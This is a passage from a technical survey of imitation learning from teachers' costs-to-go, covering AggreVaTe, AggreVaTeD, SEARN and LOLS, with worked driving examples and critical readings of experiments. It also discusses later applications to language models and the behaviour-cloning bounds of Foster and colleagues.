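The one-step improvement, G, is how much the best single action would reduce the cost compared with the teacher's action if the teacher made all later decisions, summed over the states the learners visit. The learners beat the teacher on average when G is larger than T(ε_class + ε_regret).

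At the bend, G is 1 with teacher B. If B wastes 1 at each of five bends on a longer road with 100 decisions, G is 5. A learner with ε_class + ε_regret = 0.02 loses 100 × 0.02 = 2 of this and still does 3 better than B. With teacher A, who already steers left, the bend adds nothing to G.

However, AggreVaTe can only find improvements that lower the cost when the teacher takes over afterwards. Suppose a tunnel would lower the cost by 4, but B always turns round once inside. Whenever the learner tries the entrance, B takes over and drives back out, and the recorded cost is higher than for staying on the road. AggreVaTe therefore learns to avoid the tunnel. It would have to change two or more decisions at once to discover the shortcut.

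With several teachers, the learner can be held to a higher standard. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) introduced MAMBA, whose benchmark is the best value any teacher could achieve from each state. If teacher A is better on bends and teacher B on hills, the learner can aim for A's cost-to-go on bends and B's on hills. According to *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023), MAMBA needs a lot of data and does badly when all the teachers are poor. The paper's own method extends the set of teachers so that the learner can keep improving in that case.

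### The price of predicting costs

The first theorem assumes unlimited data and does not say how the learner gets from recorded costs to a policy. A second theorem covers a learner that predicts the costs by regression and chooses the actions to try uniformly at random. After many rounds, the excess cost is at most

2 √|A| · T · √ε̂_class

where |A| is the number of actions. Here ε̂_class is a regression regret: the average squared error of the best model in the class, minus the squared error that no model could avoid.

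The factor of 2 arises because the learner can overestimate the cost of a good action and underestimate the cost of a bad one. If it predicts 2.6 for left and 2.5 for straight, it goes straight and loses 1, although neither prediction is off by more than 0.6. So the loss in a state is at most twice the largest prediction error in that state. But training controls the average squared error over randomly chosen actions. The largest squared error can be up to |A| times this average, and taking the square root turns squared errors back into costs.

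With T = 100 and five actions, the bound is about 447 times the square root of the regression regret. A regret of 0.0001 gives about 4.5. A regret of 0.01 gives about 45, nearly half the maximum cost of an attempt, even though it corresponds to predictions that are off by about 0.1 for costs that can be as high as 100. To halve the bound, the learner must cut the regret to a quarter. The term that accounts for a limited number of attempts is under two square roots, so halving its contribution takes sixteen times as many attempts.

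This is a worst case. At the cliff bend, errors of 0.4 in each prediction do no harm, because left still has the lowest predicted cost. Ross and Bagnell note that the square root comes from using squared-error regression, and that other ways of training the classifier avoid it.

### AggreVaTeD, the version for neural networks

Retraining on all the data takes longer each round, which is awkward for a large neural network. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) replaced the retraining with gradient steps. Its algorithm, AggreVaTeD (the last D stands for "differentiable"), runs the current network for K attempts, obtains the teacher's cost-to-go in the states the network visits, and adjusts the network's weights once. It can then discard the data.

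If π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in state s, the gradient for a state is

Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

and the network moves against it. At the bend, a network that gives each action a probability of one third has an expected cost of (2 + 3 + 10) / 3 = 5. A typical network then becomes more likely to steer left (3 below the average), slightly more likely to go straight (2 below) and much less likely to steer right (5 above). If there are too many possible actions to list, as with continuous steering, AggreVaTeD uses only the cost of the action that the network took.

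The original guarantee does not apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. For simpler policies, Sun and colleagues prove results that show how much a teacher's costs can help. In one example, the learner must find the best leaf of a binary tree by going left or right at each level. Without a teacher, any reinforcement learning algorithm accumulates an excess cost that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of states. With exact costs-to-go from an optimal teacher, the learner can discard half of the remaining tree at each comparison, and the excess cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. This advantage depends on the teacher being optimal, because a teacher that takes the wrong branch further down can make the better half of the tree look worse.

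The experiments used trained programs as teachers. For two small control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), the teacher came with a network that predicted the cost-to-go of every action. AggreVaTeD beat its teacher by 25% on CartPole and 5.8% on Acrobot. For two simulated walking robots, AggreVaTeD had to estimate each cost-to-go from a single roll-out, in which the teacher finished the episode. It beat the teacher by 5.4% on Walker and reached 97% of the teacher's performance on Hopper. These figures are for the best policy so far in each run, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

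The walking-robot experiments also show how much work AggreVaTeD can require from a teacher. Each round had 50 attempts of 100 decisions. If every visited state needs its own roll-out, the teacher has to finish up to 5,000 attempts per round, each from a different state, which a program in a simulator can do but a person can't.

In another test, AggreVaTeD learned to parse handwritten algebra from images, using teacher costs derived from the correct parse trees. It trained a network with memory that assigned 92.4% of symbols to the right parent in the tree, compared with 81.3% when behaviour cloning trained the same kind of network. DAgger scored 83.2%, but Sun and colleagues took that figure from an earlier project that used a different model without memory. With a memoryless network, AggreVaTeD scored 85.1% or 80.0%, depending on the type of gradient step. Memory therefore probably explains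 most of the lead over DAgger, and the comparison doesn't show that costs are better than labels for this task.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) says that AggreVaTeD requires a teacher who is always available and provides a value function. This is fair, except that roll-outs can replace the value function. The paper also says that AggreVaTeD "cannot learn to improve upon the expert", which is true of DAgger but contradicts both the theory of AggreVaTeD and its results on three of the four control tasks.

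### A human teacher with limited time

There is much less evidence about AggreVaTeD with human teachers. In *Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Niu and Gu (2020) tried both DAgger and AggreVaTeD on a simulated robot that had to cross a maze. A person used a mouse to show the next intermediate target, and a separately trained controller moved the robot there. DAgger learned to choose these targets within a reasonable number of episodes, but AggreVaTeD did not improve the policy in a similar number, so Niu and Gu dropped it. Their user study, in which five people taught the robot for 100 episodes per method, compared only versions of DAgger.

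Niu and Gu blame sparse rewards and the limited time a person can spend. The robot received a reward only at the final goal, so a poor policy could practise for a long time without learning anything from the reward. Sun and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on Acrobot, where ordinary reinforcement learning often failed because random policies almost never earned a reward. AggreVaTeD learned quickly on the same task because its teacher could earn the reward.

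The two findings are compatible if the amount of feedback matters most. A teacher who finishes an attempt turns a distant reward into a useful cost, but if each episode tests one action, 100 episodes yield only 100 such costs, while DAgger gets a label at every decision. Niu and Gu's result is only a practical warning, because they give no figures for AggreVaTeD and don't explain how they obtained the person's cost-to-go.

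### Language models and off-road driving

AggreVaTe suits language models better than physical robots because a second model can continue any unfinished text, and bad attempts do no damage in training. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) applied AggreVaTeD to language models. The learner writes the start of a text, a guide model completes it, and a reward function scores the result. A value network learns to predict the reward that the guide will get from each point, and the learner increases the probability of tokens that lead to a higher reward than predicted. The aim is to match or beat the guide, which is possible for the same reason that a learner can beat teacher B.

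The difference between labels and costs also matters in recent work on distillation. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher model may differ from a student on the next token because of style or because the student is heading for a wrong answer, and the teacher's probabilities alone don't show which. The paper therefore defines a "teacher advantage", which is positive if the teacher gives more probability than the student to tokens that lead to success, and negative if following the teacher would hurt the student.

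*TADPO* (2026) uses a teacher's measured returns in off-road driving. The student practises by itself with a variant of PPO and also learns from the teacher's drives. It learns from a teacher's action only if the rest of that drive earned more than the student expected to earn from the same state. This filter made training more stable and led to higher rewards. But the teacher's drives cover only the states the teacher reaches, so unlike AggreVaTe, TADPO doesn't measure how well the teacher would do after the student's mistakes.

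Some other methods need no measured costs. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) class AggreVaTe as "value feedback" to distinguish it from their own approach, which models the teacher's values but queries the teacher only for actions.

### A road that only the teacher can drive

AggreVaTe assumes that the learner will eventually drive about as well as the teacher. Ross and Bagnell describe a case where it never does. One road to the goal is short and narrow, with cliffs on both sides, and the other is longer but safe. The teacher takes the narrow road. Every policy in the learner's class would fall off it, but some could drive the long road safely.

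Suppose 20 decisions remain at the fork. The teacher's cost-to-go is 4 by the narrow road and 7 by the long one. The best policy in the class would have a total cost of 8 on the long road but 17 on the narrow road, where it falls after a few decisions. AggreVaTe measures both roads with the teacher driving, so it records 4 and 7. The learner therefore learns to take the narrow road and ends up with a cost of 17 instead of 8.

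More rounds don't help. Once the learners are on the narrow road, the dataset fills with states in which every policy in the class does badly. Those states count equally against all policies, including one that would have taken the long road and never reached them. At the fork, the long road still looks worse by 3. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees very little, because Tε_class includes the entire excess of 13 over the teacher's cost. DAgger would fail the same way, since the teacher labels the fork "narrow".

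The example also shows that AggreVaTe's guarantee is agnostic only in a limited sense. It doesn't require the class to contain a perfect copy of the teacher, but it measures the class's shortcomings by the teacher's cost-to-go. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) sets the more demanding goal of doing nearly as well as the best policy in the class, whether or not that policy is optimal. On these roads, that would mean a cost of about 8.

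A similar problem arises when a small language model learns from a much larger one. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) shows that a small step towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward, because the student, not the teacher, has to continue from there. Its method weights each of the teacher's actions by the student's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the student's average if the student carries on afterwards. At the fork, this weighting would count against the narrow road. LOLS also lets the learner finish some attempts. If a learner that can already manage the long road finishes them, the measured cost at the fork would be 17 instead of 4 for the narrow road and 8 instead of 7 for the long one.

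## How LOLS learns from a poor teacher

If the teacher finishes half of the attempts from the fork and the learner finishes the other half, LOLS records an average cost of 10.5 for the narrow road and 7.5 for the long one, so the learner takes the long road, which it can manage.

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed LOLS to work even with a bad teacher (*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, 2015). They designed it for structured prediction, where a program makes many interdependent choices, such as the part of speech of every word in a sentence.

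### Building an answer one decision at a time

Learning to search turns structured prediction into a series of decisions. To tag "John saw Mary", a program might go from left to right and choose noun, verb, noun. To parse a sentence, it repeatedly chooses whether to take in the next word or attach a word to a parent on its left or right. The state is the sentence plus the choices so far. The only loss comes at the end and measures how far the finished output is from the correct one.

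The teacher here is a program with access to the correct answer. For tagging, it picks the correct tag. Parsing is harder, because after a mistake the parser may no longer be able to build the correct tree, and the teacher has to find the best tree still possible. For years, the usual teacher for this kind of parser chose well in obvious cases and arbitrarily in the rest.

SEARN, which Daumé, Langford and Marcu described in *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), starts with the teacher as its current policy. In each round, it runs the current policy on the training sentences, tries every action in each state it reaches, and uses the current policy to finish each output. It trains a cost-sensitive classifier on the resulting losses, then mixes the classifier into the current policy by choosing randomly between the new classifier and the old policy before every decision. The teacher's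 share shrinks with every round. At the end, SEARN removes the teacher because new sentences come without correct answers.

If ℓ_avg is the average cost-sensitive loss of the classifiers and c_max is the expected loss of the worst possible output, the final policy's loss is at most

J(teacher) + 2T ln(T) ℓ_avg + (1 + ln T) c_max / T

For T = 100, the theorem gives each new classifier a share of one in a million and needs about 9 million rounds. Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic and tune the share on held-out data instead. The more serious limitation is that the bound only compares the learner with the teacher, so if the teacher is nearly useless, a policy almost as good may be useless too.

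### The LOLS procedure

In LOLS a round is one training example. Each round i from 1 to N has six steps:

1. Build a teacher from the correct answer to example i.
2. For each decision t from 1 to T, let the current learner π̂ᵢ make the first t − 1 decisions.
3. Try every available action in the state the learner has reached.
4. After each action, let the teacher finish the output with probability β, or the learner with probability 1 − β.
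5. Subtract the lowest of these losses from all of them, and store the differences as the costs of the actions in that state.
6. Update the learner on the T new examples.

When LOLS picks the teacher or the learner to finish an output, the one it picks makes all the remaining decisions, whereas SEARN draws again at every decision. In theory, LOLS returns all the learners and picks one at random for each use, but in practice keeping the latest is enough.

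LOLS, like AggreVaTe, needs a teacher that can take over and the loss of every finished attempt. It also has to return to the same state to try each action there, which AggreVaTe does not. A sentence with 50 decisions and three possible actions at each can take 150 roll-outs. Returning to a state is easy with text because the program only has to keep the partial output, but learning to drive a car would require a simulator that can save and restore its state. With β = 1, LOLS is almost the same as AggreVaTe.

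Suppose the learner at the cliff bend has a third teacher, C, who drives very slowly through the curves that follow a clean left turn. The learner has already learned to drive such curves well elsewhere on the road.

| Who drives after the bend | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher C | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Learner | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Even mixture (β = 0.5) | 4 | 4.5 | 10 |

AggreVaTe would use only the first row and go straight, which has a cost of 4 once the learner drives alone. LOLS with β = 0.5 steers left, which has a cost of 2. The mixture favours left for any β below 2/3, so a learner with a higher β relies too much on C and still steers wrongly at the bend.

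A single visit to the bend can also give LOLS misleading costs. If C happens to finish the attempt that went left and the learner finishes the one that went straight, the recorded costs are 6 for left and 4 for straight. The recorded costs average out to the values in the last row only over many visits to similar states.

### Who starts and who finishes

The choice of roll-in policy, which acts before the decision under study, and roll-out policy, which acts after it, covers a whole family of algorithms. *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019) derives DAgger, AggreVaTe and LOLS from one objective by varying these two policies and the cost function. Chang and colleagues work out what goes wrong with each combination:

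| Roll-in | Teacher rolls out | Mixture rolls out | Learner rolls out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | can fail in states the teacher never reaches | same failure | same failure |
| Learner | can miss large improvements | recommended | ordinary reinforcement learning |

The first counterexample concerns a teacher that rolls in. Two equally good routes pass a rock, each leading to its own junction. The teacher always passes on the left, so training covers only the left-hand junction. If the teacher also finishes the attempts, it takes the right turn at either junction, so both routes have a recorded cost of zero. The learner may therefore pass on the right and reach a junction it has never trained on, where it takes the wrong turn half the time despite having zero training error.

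Letting the learner do some of the roll-outs doesn't fix this. In the second counterexample, the learner can't tell the two ways apart, so it picks one at random. Some of its roll-outs go through the right-hand junction, but LOLS compares actions only where the roll-in ends, and the teacher's roll-ins never end there. If the learner does the roll-ins, some of them end at that junction, and LOLS compares the two turns.

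In the third counterexample, the learner rolls in and a suboptimal teacher rolls out. Suppose, with made-up losses, that the first choice, a or b, leads to one of two states that look identical to the learner. In both, the teacher chooses c, for a loss of 1 after a and 1.1 after b. The learner has found that d is slightly better after a, with a loss of 0.9. Because the states look identical, it would also choose d after b, where the loss is 0. The teacher's roll-outs give losses of 1 for a and 1.1 for b, so the learner keeps choosing a, although switching to b would eliminate its loss. With β = 0.5, the average losses are 0.95 for a and 0.55 for b, so the learner switches to b.

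If the learner does all the roll-ins and roll-outs, the teacher has no influence, and the learner has to find good behaviour by trial and error.

### Matching the teacher or improving on it

Chang and colleagues' main theorem covers the policy that picks one of the N learners at random before each attempt. It states that

β [J(learner) − J(teacher)] + (1 − β) Σₜ [J(learner) − Jₜ] ≤ T δ_N, for t from 1 to T

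Jₜ is the lowest total cost possible if a policy from the model class makes decision t and the learner makes all the others. The first bracket is how much worse the learner does than the teacher, and the second is how much the learner could lower its total cost by changing decision t alone. A policy is locally optimal if no such change lowers its cost.

δ_N is the learner's average roll-out cost per decision, minus the average of

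β minₐ Q_teacher(s, a) + (1 − β) minₐ Q_learner(s, a)

where the subscripts show who acts after the action a.

Suppose β = 0.5 and Tδ_N = 0.5. Then the first bracket and the sum of the possible savings add up to at most 1. If the teacher is optimal, neither part can be negative, so the learner's cost is at most 1 above the teacher's and its possible savings total at most 1.

With a bad teacher, the first bracket can be negative. If the learner's total cost is 10 below the teacher's, the possible savings can total up to 11, so the learner may be far from locally optimal. This is possible only because the learner has beaten the teacher by a wide margin; if it only matched the teacher, the savings could total at most 1.

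AggreVaTe can correct teacher B's mistake at the bend, so Chang and colleagues overstate the case when they write that earlier algorithms could not improve on the teacher. LOLS can also find actions that help only if the learner, rather than the teacher, continues from there. In the earlier tunnel example, where B always turned round inside, LOLS could discover the shortcut if the learner would drive on through. If the learner would turn round too, staying out of the tunnel is locally optimal, and LOLS gets no signal to change.

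### A remaining gap and a very long climb

With an unrestricted model class, a learner can eventually bring δ_N to zero when β = 1, but may not be able to when β is between 0 and 1, even with unlimited data. For example, at the bend with teacher C, the best action is straight, at 5, for the teacher's roll-outs and left, at 2, for the learner's. The benchmark averages these to 3.5. But the learner has to choose one action for both kinds of roll-out, and the best average it can get is 4, by steering left.

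Steering left is the right choice here, but the gap of 0.5 still weakens the guarantee. If all ten decisions in an attempt were like this, the right-hand side of the theorem would be at least 5 however long the learner trained. The gap appears only where the best action under the teacher's roll-outs differs from the best under the learner's, which is likely to happen often with a poor teacher.

Chang and colleagues would prefer to bound the two parts of the theorem separately, but they show that reaching a local optimum can take an exponential number of updates. In their construction, each of T decisions has two actions, and the policy sees only which decision it is at. A policy is then a string of T zeros and ones, and changing one decision flips one digit. The algorithm is given the exact total cost of every policy one flip away, which is more information than LOLS has. At each update,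 it moves to whichever of these policies has the lowest total cost.

With T = 3, suitable costs force the search through 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110. When it moves to 001, it has already rejected 010 and 100 because their costs are higher, so it can't pass through them later. Costs can keep decreasing along a path that avoids every rejected neighbour. The longest such path has a length proportional to 2ᵀ, and 2³⁰ is about a billion.

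This is a worst case with an arbitrary starting policy. The construction doesn't work for Hamming loss (the number of wrong tags in a sequence), and real tasks may be much easier.

### Parsing with a bad teacher

The experiments covered three tasks and set the mixture parameter β to 0.5. The most informative task was parsing sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with three teachers. The optimal teacher always chose actions leading to the best tree still possible, the suboptimal one was the older program that chose well only in obvious cases, and the bad one chose arbitrarily among the legal actions. The scores are the percentage of words for which the parser picked the correct parent. The learner rolled in for every method except SEARN.

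| Teacher | Teacher rolls out | Mixture (LOLS) | Learner rolls out | SEARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 84.0 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 63.4 |

Replacing the optimal teacher with the bad one lowered the score by 14.9 points when the teacher finished every attempt, but by 1.1 points with LOLS. The suboptimal teacher is the most realistic test because developers had used it in practice. With that teacher, the mixture scored 3.1 points higher than the teacher's roll-outs.

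Chang and colleagues report no measure of spread, but the fourth column gives a rough idea of the noise. As they describe this setting, the learner never consults the teacher, so all three scores should be the same, but they differ by up to 0.7 points. The 0.2-point difference between LOLS and teacher roll-outs with the optimal teacher is therefore probably noise. LOLS's 1.9-point lead over the learner alone with the bad teacher is harder to dismiss as noise, but it is also harder to explain, because it is unclear what a parser could learn from arbitrary roll-outs.

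Rolling in with the teacher did particularly badly when the teacher was bad. In that case, mixture roll-outs scored 65.4, compared with 68.7 for teacher roll-outs.

Mixing the teacher's and learner's roll-outs clearly hurt accuracy in part-of-speech tagging. When the learner rolled in, accuracy was 95.61% with the teacher's roll-outs and 94.13% with LOLS's mixture. A tagger that ignores earlier tags makes the same number of later errors whichever tag comes before, so the difference between its roll-outs is exactly the error from one wrong tag. The learner's roll-outs probably add noise, because its later choices can depend on earlier tags.

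SEARN scored 94.88% on tagging. Chang and colleagues' own tagging figures contradict their statement that LOLS significantly outperforms SEARN on all tasks. Even where LOLS does better, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the roll-outs, because SEARN also trained in batches and drew a new policy at every decision.

The third task was classifying network intrusions by working down a small tree of categories. When the learner rolled in, the average cost was 0.266 or 0.267 for every roll-out policy, even with a bad teacher, so this task gives little evidence about whether mixing helps. The choice of roll-in policy mattered much more. When the bad teacher rolled in, the average cost was 1.670 with its own roll-outs and 1.664 with the mixture.

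### When only one output gets a score

LOLS needs many roll-outs from each state, which is impossible if every output has to go to a real user. Chang and colleagues give the example of laying out a busy web page. The program chooses the items, positions and fonts, and visitors' behaviour gives a score only for the page they see. The teacher is the existing rule-based system, so just copying it would be pointless.

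The LOLS variant for this setting, the structured contextual bandit, usually follows one of the policies learned so far, but explores with a small probability ε. When it explores, it picks a random decision t, lets the learner act up to that point, tries one random action, and has either the teacher or the learner make the remaining decisions. It then multiplies the observed loss by the number of possible actions, |A|, and records zero for the actions it didn't try. For example, if there are three actions and trying the second leads to a loss of 0.4, the recorded losses are 0, 1.2 and 0. Each action is tried a third of the time, so the recorded losses average out to the true ones.

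For a suitable ε, the average regret is at most on the order of

(|A|T)^(2/3) (log(N|Π|) / N)^(1/3) + T δ_class

where |Π| is the number of policies in the model class and δ_class is the value that δ_N approaches after many rounds. The regret compares the learner with a mixture of the teacher and the best changes to single decisions. To halve the first term, the learner needs roughly eight times as many rounds. Chang and colleagues' experiments cover only the version with full feedback.

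This variant no longer needs the correct answer or repeated restarts, but it still needs numerical feedback. The same is true of *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016), in which a user scores one sampled translation and there is no teacher. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (2016) also includes a learner that receives only a relative judgement of two outputs. A score can be averaged with other scores or compared with the score of an earlier output, while a comparison only relates the two outputs the user sees.

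### Switching from the guide to the learner

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* adapts both AggreVaTeD and LOLS to language models. It first adds an algorithm called PPO++, which reverses the roles that the guide model and the learner have in AggreVaTeD. In some attempts, the guide model writes the beginning of a text and the learner completes it. In the rest, the learner writes the whole text, as in ordinary PPO.

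The guide's openings take the learner to promising states it would rarely find by itself. If the openings cover the states a near-optimal policy would visit, the learner can in theory approach that policy, even if the guide finishes texts badly. PPO++ avoids the problem in the first LOLS counterexample, where the teacher also rolls in, because it trains on every token the learner writes after the guide's opening, including those that follow the learner's own mistakes.

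The paper then tries two ways of combining AggreVaTeD and PPO++. Its version of LOLS updates the learner on a weighted average of two advantages, one calculated with the guide finishing the text and one with the learner finishing it. D²LOLS (Direct and Differentiable LOLS) instead runs AggreVaTeD for a set number of rounds and then switches to PPO++.

This avoids the gap in the LOLS guarantee, because the learner never has to fit two conflicting sets of costs at once. With teacher C, the learner would learn to go straight in the first phase. The second phase uses only the learner's own costs, 2 for left and 4 for straight, so it would switch to left. If every policy update is an improvement, D²LOLS is at least as good as the guide and locally optimal at convergence. However, the updates used in practice only approximate this condition, and convergence could take a very long time.

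In the experiments, the guide was only a fine-tuned copy of the starting model. The paper's claim that D²LOLS works best rests on very small margins. On positive film reviews, the average sentiment score was 0.97 for D²LOLS, PPO++ and plain PPO, and 0.93 for LOLS, whose three runs varied more. On writing a sentence that contains given words, D²LOLS scored 16.96 on one of the two target metrics, and LOLS and PPO both scored 16.91, with standard deviations of about 0.2.

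The paper reports no results for LOLS or D²LOLS on summarising Reddit posts. Another language model preferred PPO++'s summaries to the human-written references 55.01% of the time, compared with 54.25% for PPO and 48.98% for AggreVaTeD, from one run each. The reward in this task came from a model trained on human comparisons, so the learning algorithm received numerical rewards even though people supplied only comparisons.

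Members of the same group later developed a method that needs no live guide. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on human comparisons, then start each of the learner's attempts from a random point in a stored text. They prove that the learner can do at least as well as any policy whose behaviour the stored texts cover. In their tests with GPT-4 as the judge, the method beat PPO and DPO, which trains directly on comparisons.

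### Shared solutions in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects on mathematical and logical reasoning also have the teacher write part of a solution and the learner write the rest, mainly because a learner that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no useful reward. The learner usually finishes the solution, so the reward measures how well it does from the point where the teacher stops.

*BREAD* (2025) uses part of an expert's solution only if all the learner's own attempts fail. It starts with the first half, shortens it if the learner then always succeeds, and lengthens it if the learner always fails. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits an attempt made with expert help only for the reward it earns above the average of the learner's unaided attempts. It doesn't penalize failed attempts with help, so they don't discourage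 exploration.

Expert openings bring back the roll-in problem. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOER* that these openings lead the model into states it would rarely reach from the original question. In their experiments, an earlier method that treated the model's completions of these openings as ordinary practice collapsed early in training. Their own method uses a separate loss for the completions, shortens the openings as training goes on, and replaces any failed completion with the expert's full solution. It averaged 49.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, only 0.5 points more than the strongest alternative.

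In *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the student makes a short attempt at a solution, a stronger model, the teacher, continues it for a limited stretch, and then the student finishes it. The student trains on the final reward and also learns to match the teacher's probabilities in the stretch the teacher wrote. The teacher's probabilities were less clear as labels on the student's own failed solutions. At some points they were split between correcting the mistake and continuing with it, and the text that followed never showed a complete recovery.

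The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on hard versions of three logic games, depending on where the teacher took over.

| Start of the teacher's part | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 45.90 | 14.81 | 0.57 |
| After 512 student tokens | 50.70 | 19.25 | 3.52 |

The later start might have helped only because the first few hundred tokens of a solution contain little worth learning. To check this, Yang and colleagues replaced the student's opening in Minesweeper with one by the teacher and left the rest unchanged. Performance fell substantially, which supports the case for letting the learner roll in. Waiting too long also hurt performance. With 2,048 student tokens before the takeover, the Minesweeper score was 12.50, and more solutions hit the length limit before the student could finish.

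## When questions during practice beat recorded demonstrations

DAgger, AggreVaTe and LOLS all need a teacher to be available during training. The classic argument for accepting this requirement is the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakens this argument considerably by proving that recordings alone can give a guarantee as good as DAgger's if cloning uses a particular loss and the model class contains the teacher's policy.

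The loss is log loss, the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over every recorded decision, where π(a|s) is the probability the learner gives to the teacher's action a in state s. Language models and many cloned robot policies train with it. The assumption about the policy class is realizability, which DAgger's original guarantee did not need.

Let R be the highest possible total cost of an attempt, n the number of recordings and |Π| the number of policies in the class. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

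J(learner) − J(teacher) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon T does not appear explicitly in the bound. If a failed attempt receives a total penalty of 1 regardless of its length, as with a maths problem marked right or wrong, R is 1. If every decision can receive a penalty of up to 1, R is T, and the bound grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically.

### Why the square disappears

The proof counts attempts that contain at least one disagreement, not individual disagreements. The learner and the teacher act identically until they first disagree, so the chance p that an attempt contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Recordings of the teacher are therefore enough to estimate p. An attempt without a disagreement has the same cost as the teacher's, and an attempt with one has a cost at most R higher, so the learner's average excess cost is at most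 Rp.

p is easiest to bound when all the candidate policies are deterministic. Minimising log loss then means picking a candidate that matches every recorded action. A candidate with a given p matches all n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so one with a large p rarely does. With a million candidates and 1,000 recordings, there is a 99% chance that every candidate matching all the recordings has a p below 1.9%. At T = R = 100, the chosen policy's excess cost is then at most 1.9. In the older argument, the same recordings limit the error rate per decision to 1.9%, and multiplying by T² gives a bound of 190, which is more than an attempt can cost.

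The older argument combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. Errors do the most damage when each one ruins a different attempt, but errors spread out this way show up quickly in recordings. The errors that recordings tend to miss are concentrated in a few rare attempts, so they can ruin only those few. The T²ε bound is still correct for a given ε, but with log loss and a large enough policy class, cloning often reaches a much smaller ε than the older analysis assumed.

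Foster and colleagues tested this by cloning trained networks into new networks of the same design. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards rescaled to keep R constant, longer attempts did not make the clone noticeably worse. The clone did get worse with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex network, which makes the error depend on the horizon through log|Π|.

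### Where the horizon stays

The same thing happens if the learner has a separate rule for every decision, with nothing shared between them. The table gives the bounds for costs of up to 1 per decision, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors. Π₁ is the set of candidate rules for one decision.

| Learner | Cloning with log loss | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all decisions | T log\|Π\| / n | uT log\|Π\| / n |
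| A separate rule for each decision | T² log\|Π₁\| / n | uT log\|Π₁\| / n |

At T = 100 and u = 5, the factor in front of the logarithm is 100 for cloning and 500 for DAgger in the first row, and 10,000 for cloning and 500 for DAgger in the second. DAgger's higher factor in the first row means only that its known guarantee is weaker there, not that it learns worse than cloning.

The second row generalises results by Rajaraman and colleagues (2020 and 2021) for tasks with few states, which Foster and colleagues cite. Without interaction, the T² is unavoidable in such tasks. With |S| states and n recordings, the learner may have no example for states that make up about |S|/n of the probability at each decision. It can make a mistake at any of T decisions and lose up to T each time, which gives T²|S|/n. With an active teacher, the learner can still make the first mistake, but it can find out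 what to do next, so it loses up to u per mistake instead of T, and the total is about uT|S|/n.

Most modern learners are in the first row, because one network makes all the decisions. For that row, Foster and colleagues prove that no method, with or without questions, can guarantee an excess cost below a constant times T/n, even if u is 1 and there are only two candidate policies. Suppose one attempt in n takes place in fog, and the two candidates differ only in fog, where each wrong action adds 1 to the cost. In n attempts, the learner has about a 37% chance of never seeing fog, whether it or the teacher is driving. It then has to guess between the candidates, and a wrong guess adds T to the cost of every foggy attempt.

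Teachers that choose at random are harder to learn from. The main term of the bound becomes

√(σ² log|Π| / n)

where σ² measures how much the teacher's own random choices change the cost-to-go. A teacher that passes rocks on either side at random, equally fast, has a σ² of zero. If its choices matter a great deal, σ² can be as large as T², and the learner needs on the order of T² recordings to do anything useful. Asking questions doesn't help with this either, at least in the worst case.

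### Problems in which asking still pays

All of this assumes that the class contains the teacher's policy. If the best policy in the class still disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of its decisions, the excess cost of ordinary cloning can again reach RTε, or T²ε when every decision has a cost. Foster and colleagues can avoid this only by measuring the mismatch much more strictly.

They also construct tasks where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one, each attempt has two decisions. The teacher makes the first in a very complicated random way, and the second is simple. A learner with only recordings has to copy the first decision well, since it doesn't know how to recover from a poor one. DAgger can get the first decision wrong and learn to correct it at the second. The number of recordings that cloning needs grows with log|Π|, while the number of attempts DAgger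 needs doesn't depend on how complicated the first decision is.

In a similar task, even DAgger does poorly but AggreVaTe succeeds, because the learner can use measured costs to determine which parts of the teacher's behaviour it can ignore. Adding these costs to recorded demonstrations would not help, since they would cover only the states the teacher visited.

The third construction adds a state where the teacher's answer reveals which policy it follows everywhere else. The teacher never visits that state, so recordings don't include it, and nothing in DAgger leads the learner to it. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the policy immediately by asking. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are contrived, but the first two suggest more generally that the learner may not need to copy everything the teacher does.

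### Learning the teacher's values instead of its policy

Viano and colleagues build a method on this idea. Suppose both sides of each rock are equally fast to pass, but the teacher chooses between them by an intricate rule based on the pattern of the rock's surface. A learner that copies the teacher has to represent this rule, while one that represents only the cost-to-go just has to capture that either side is fine and that hitting the rock is bad.

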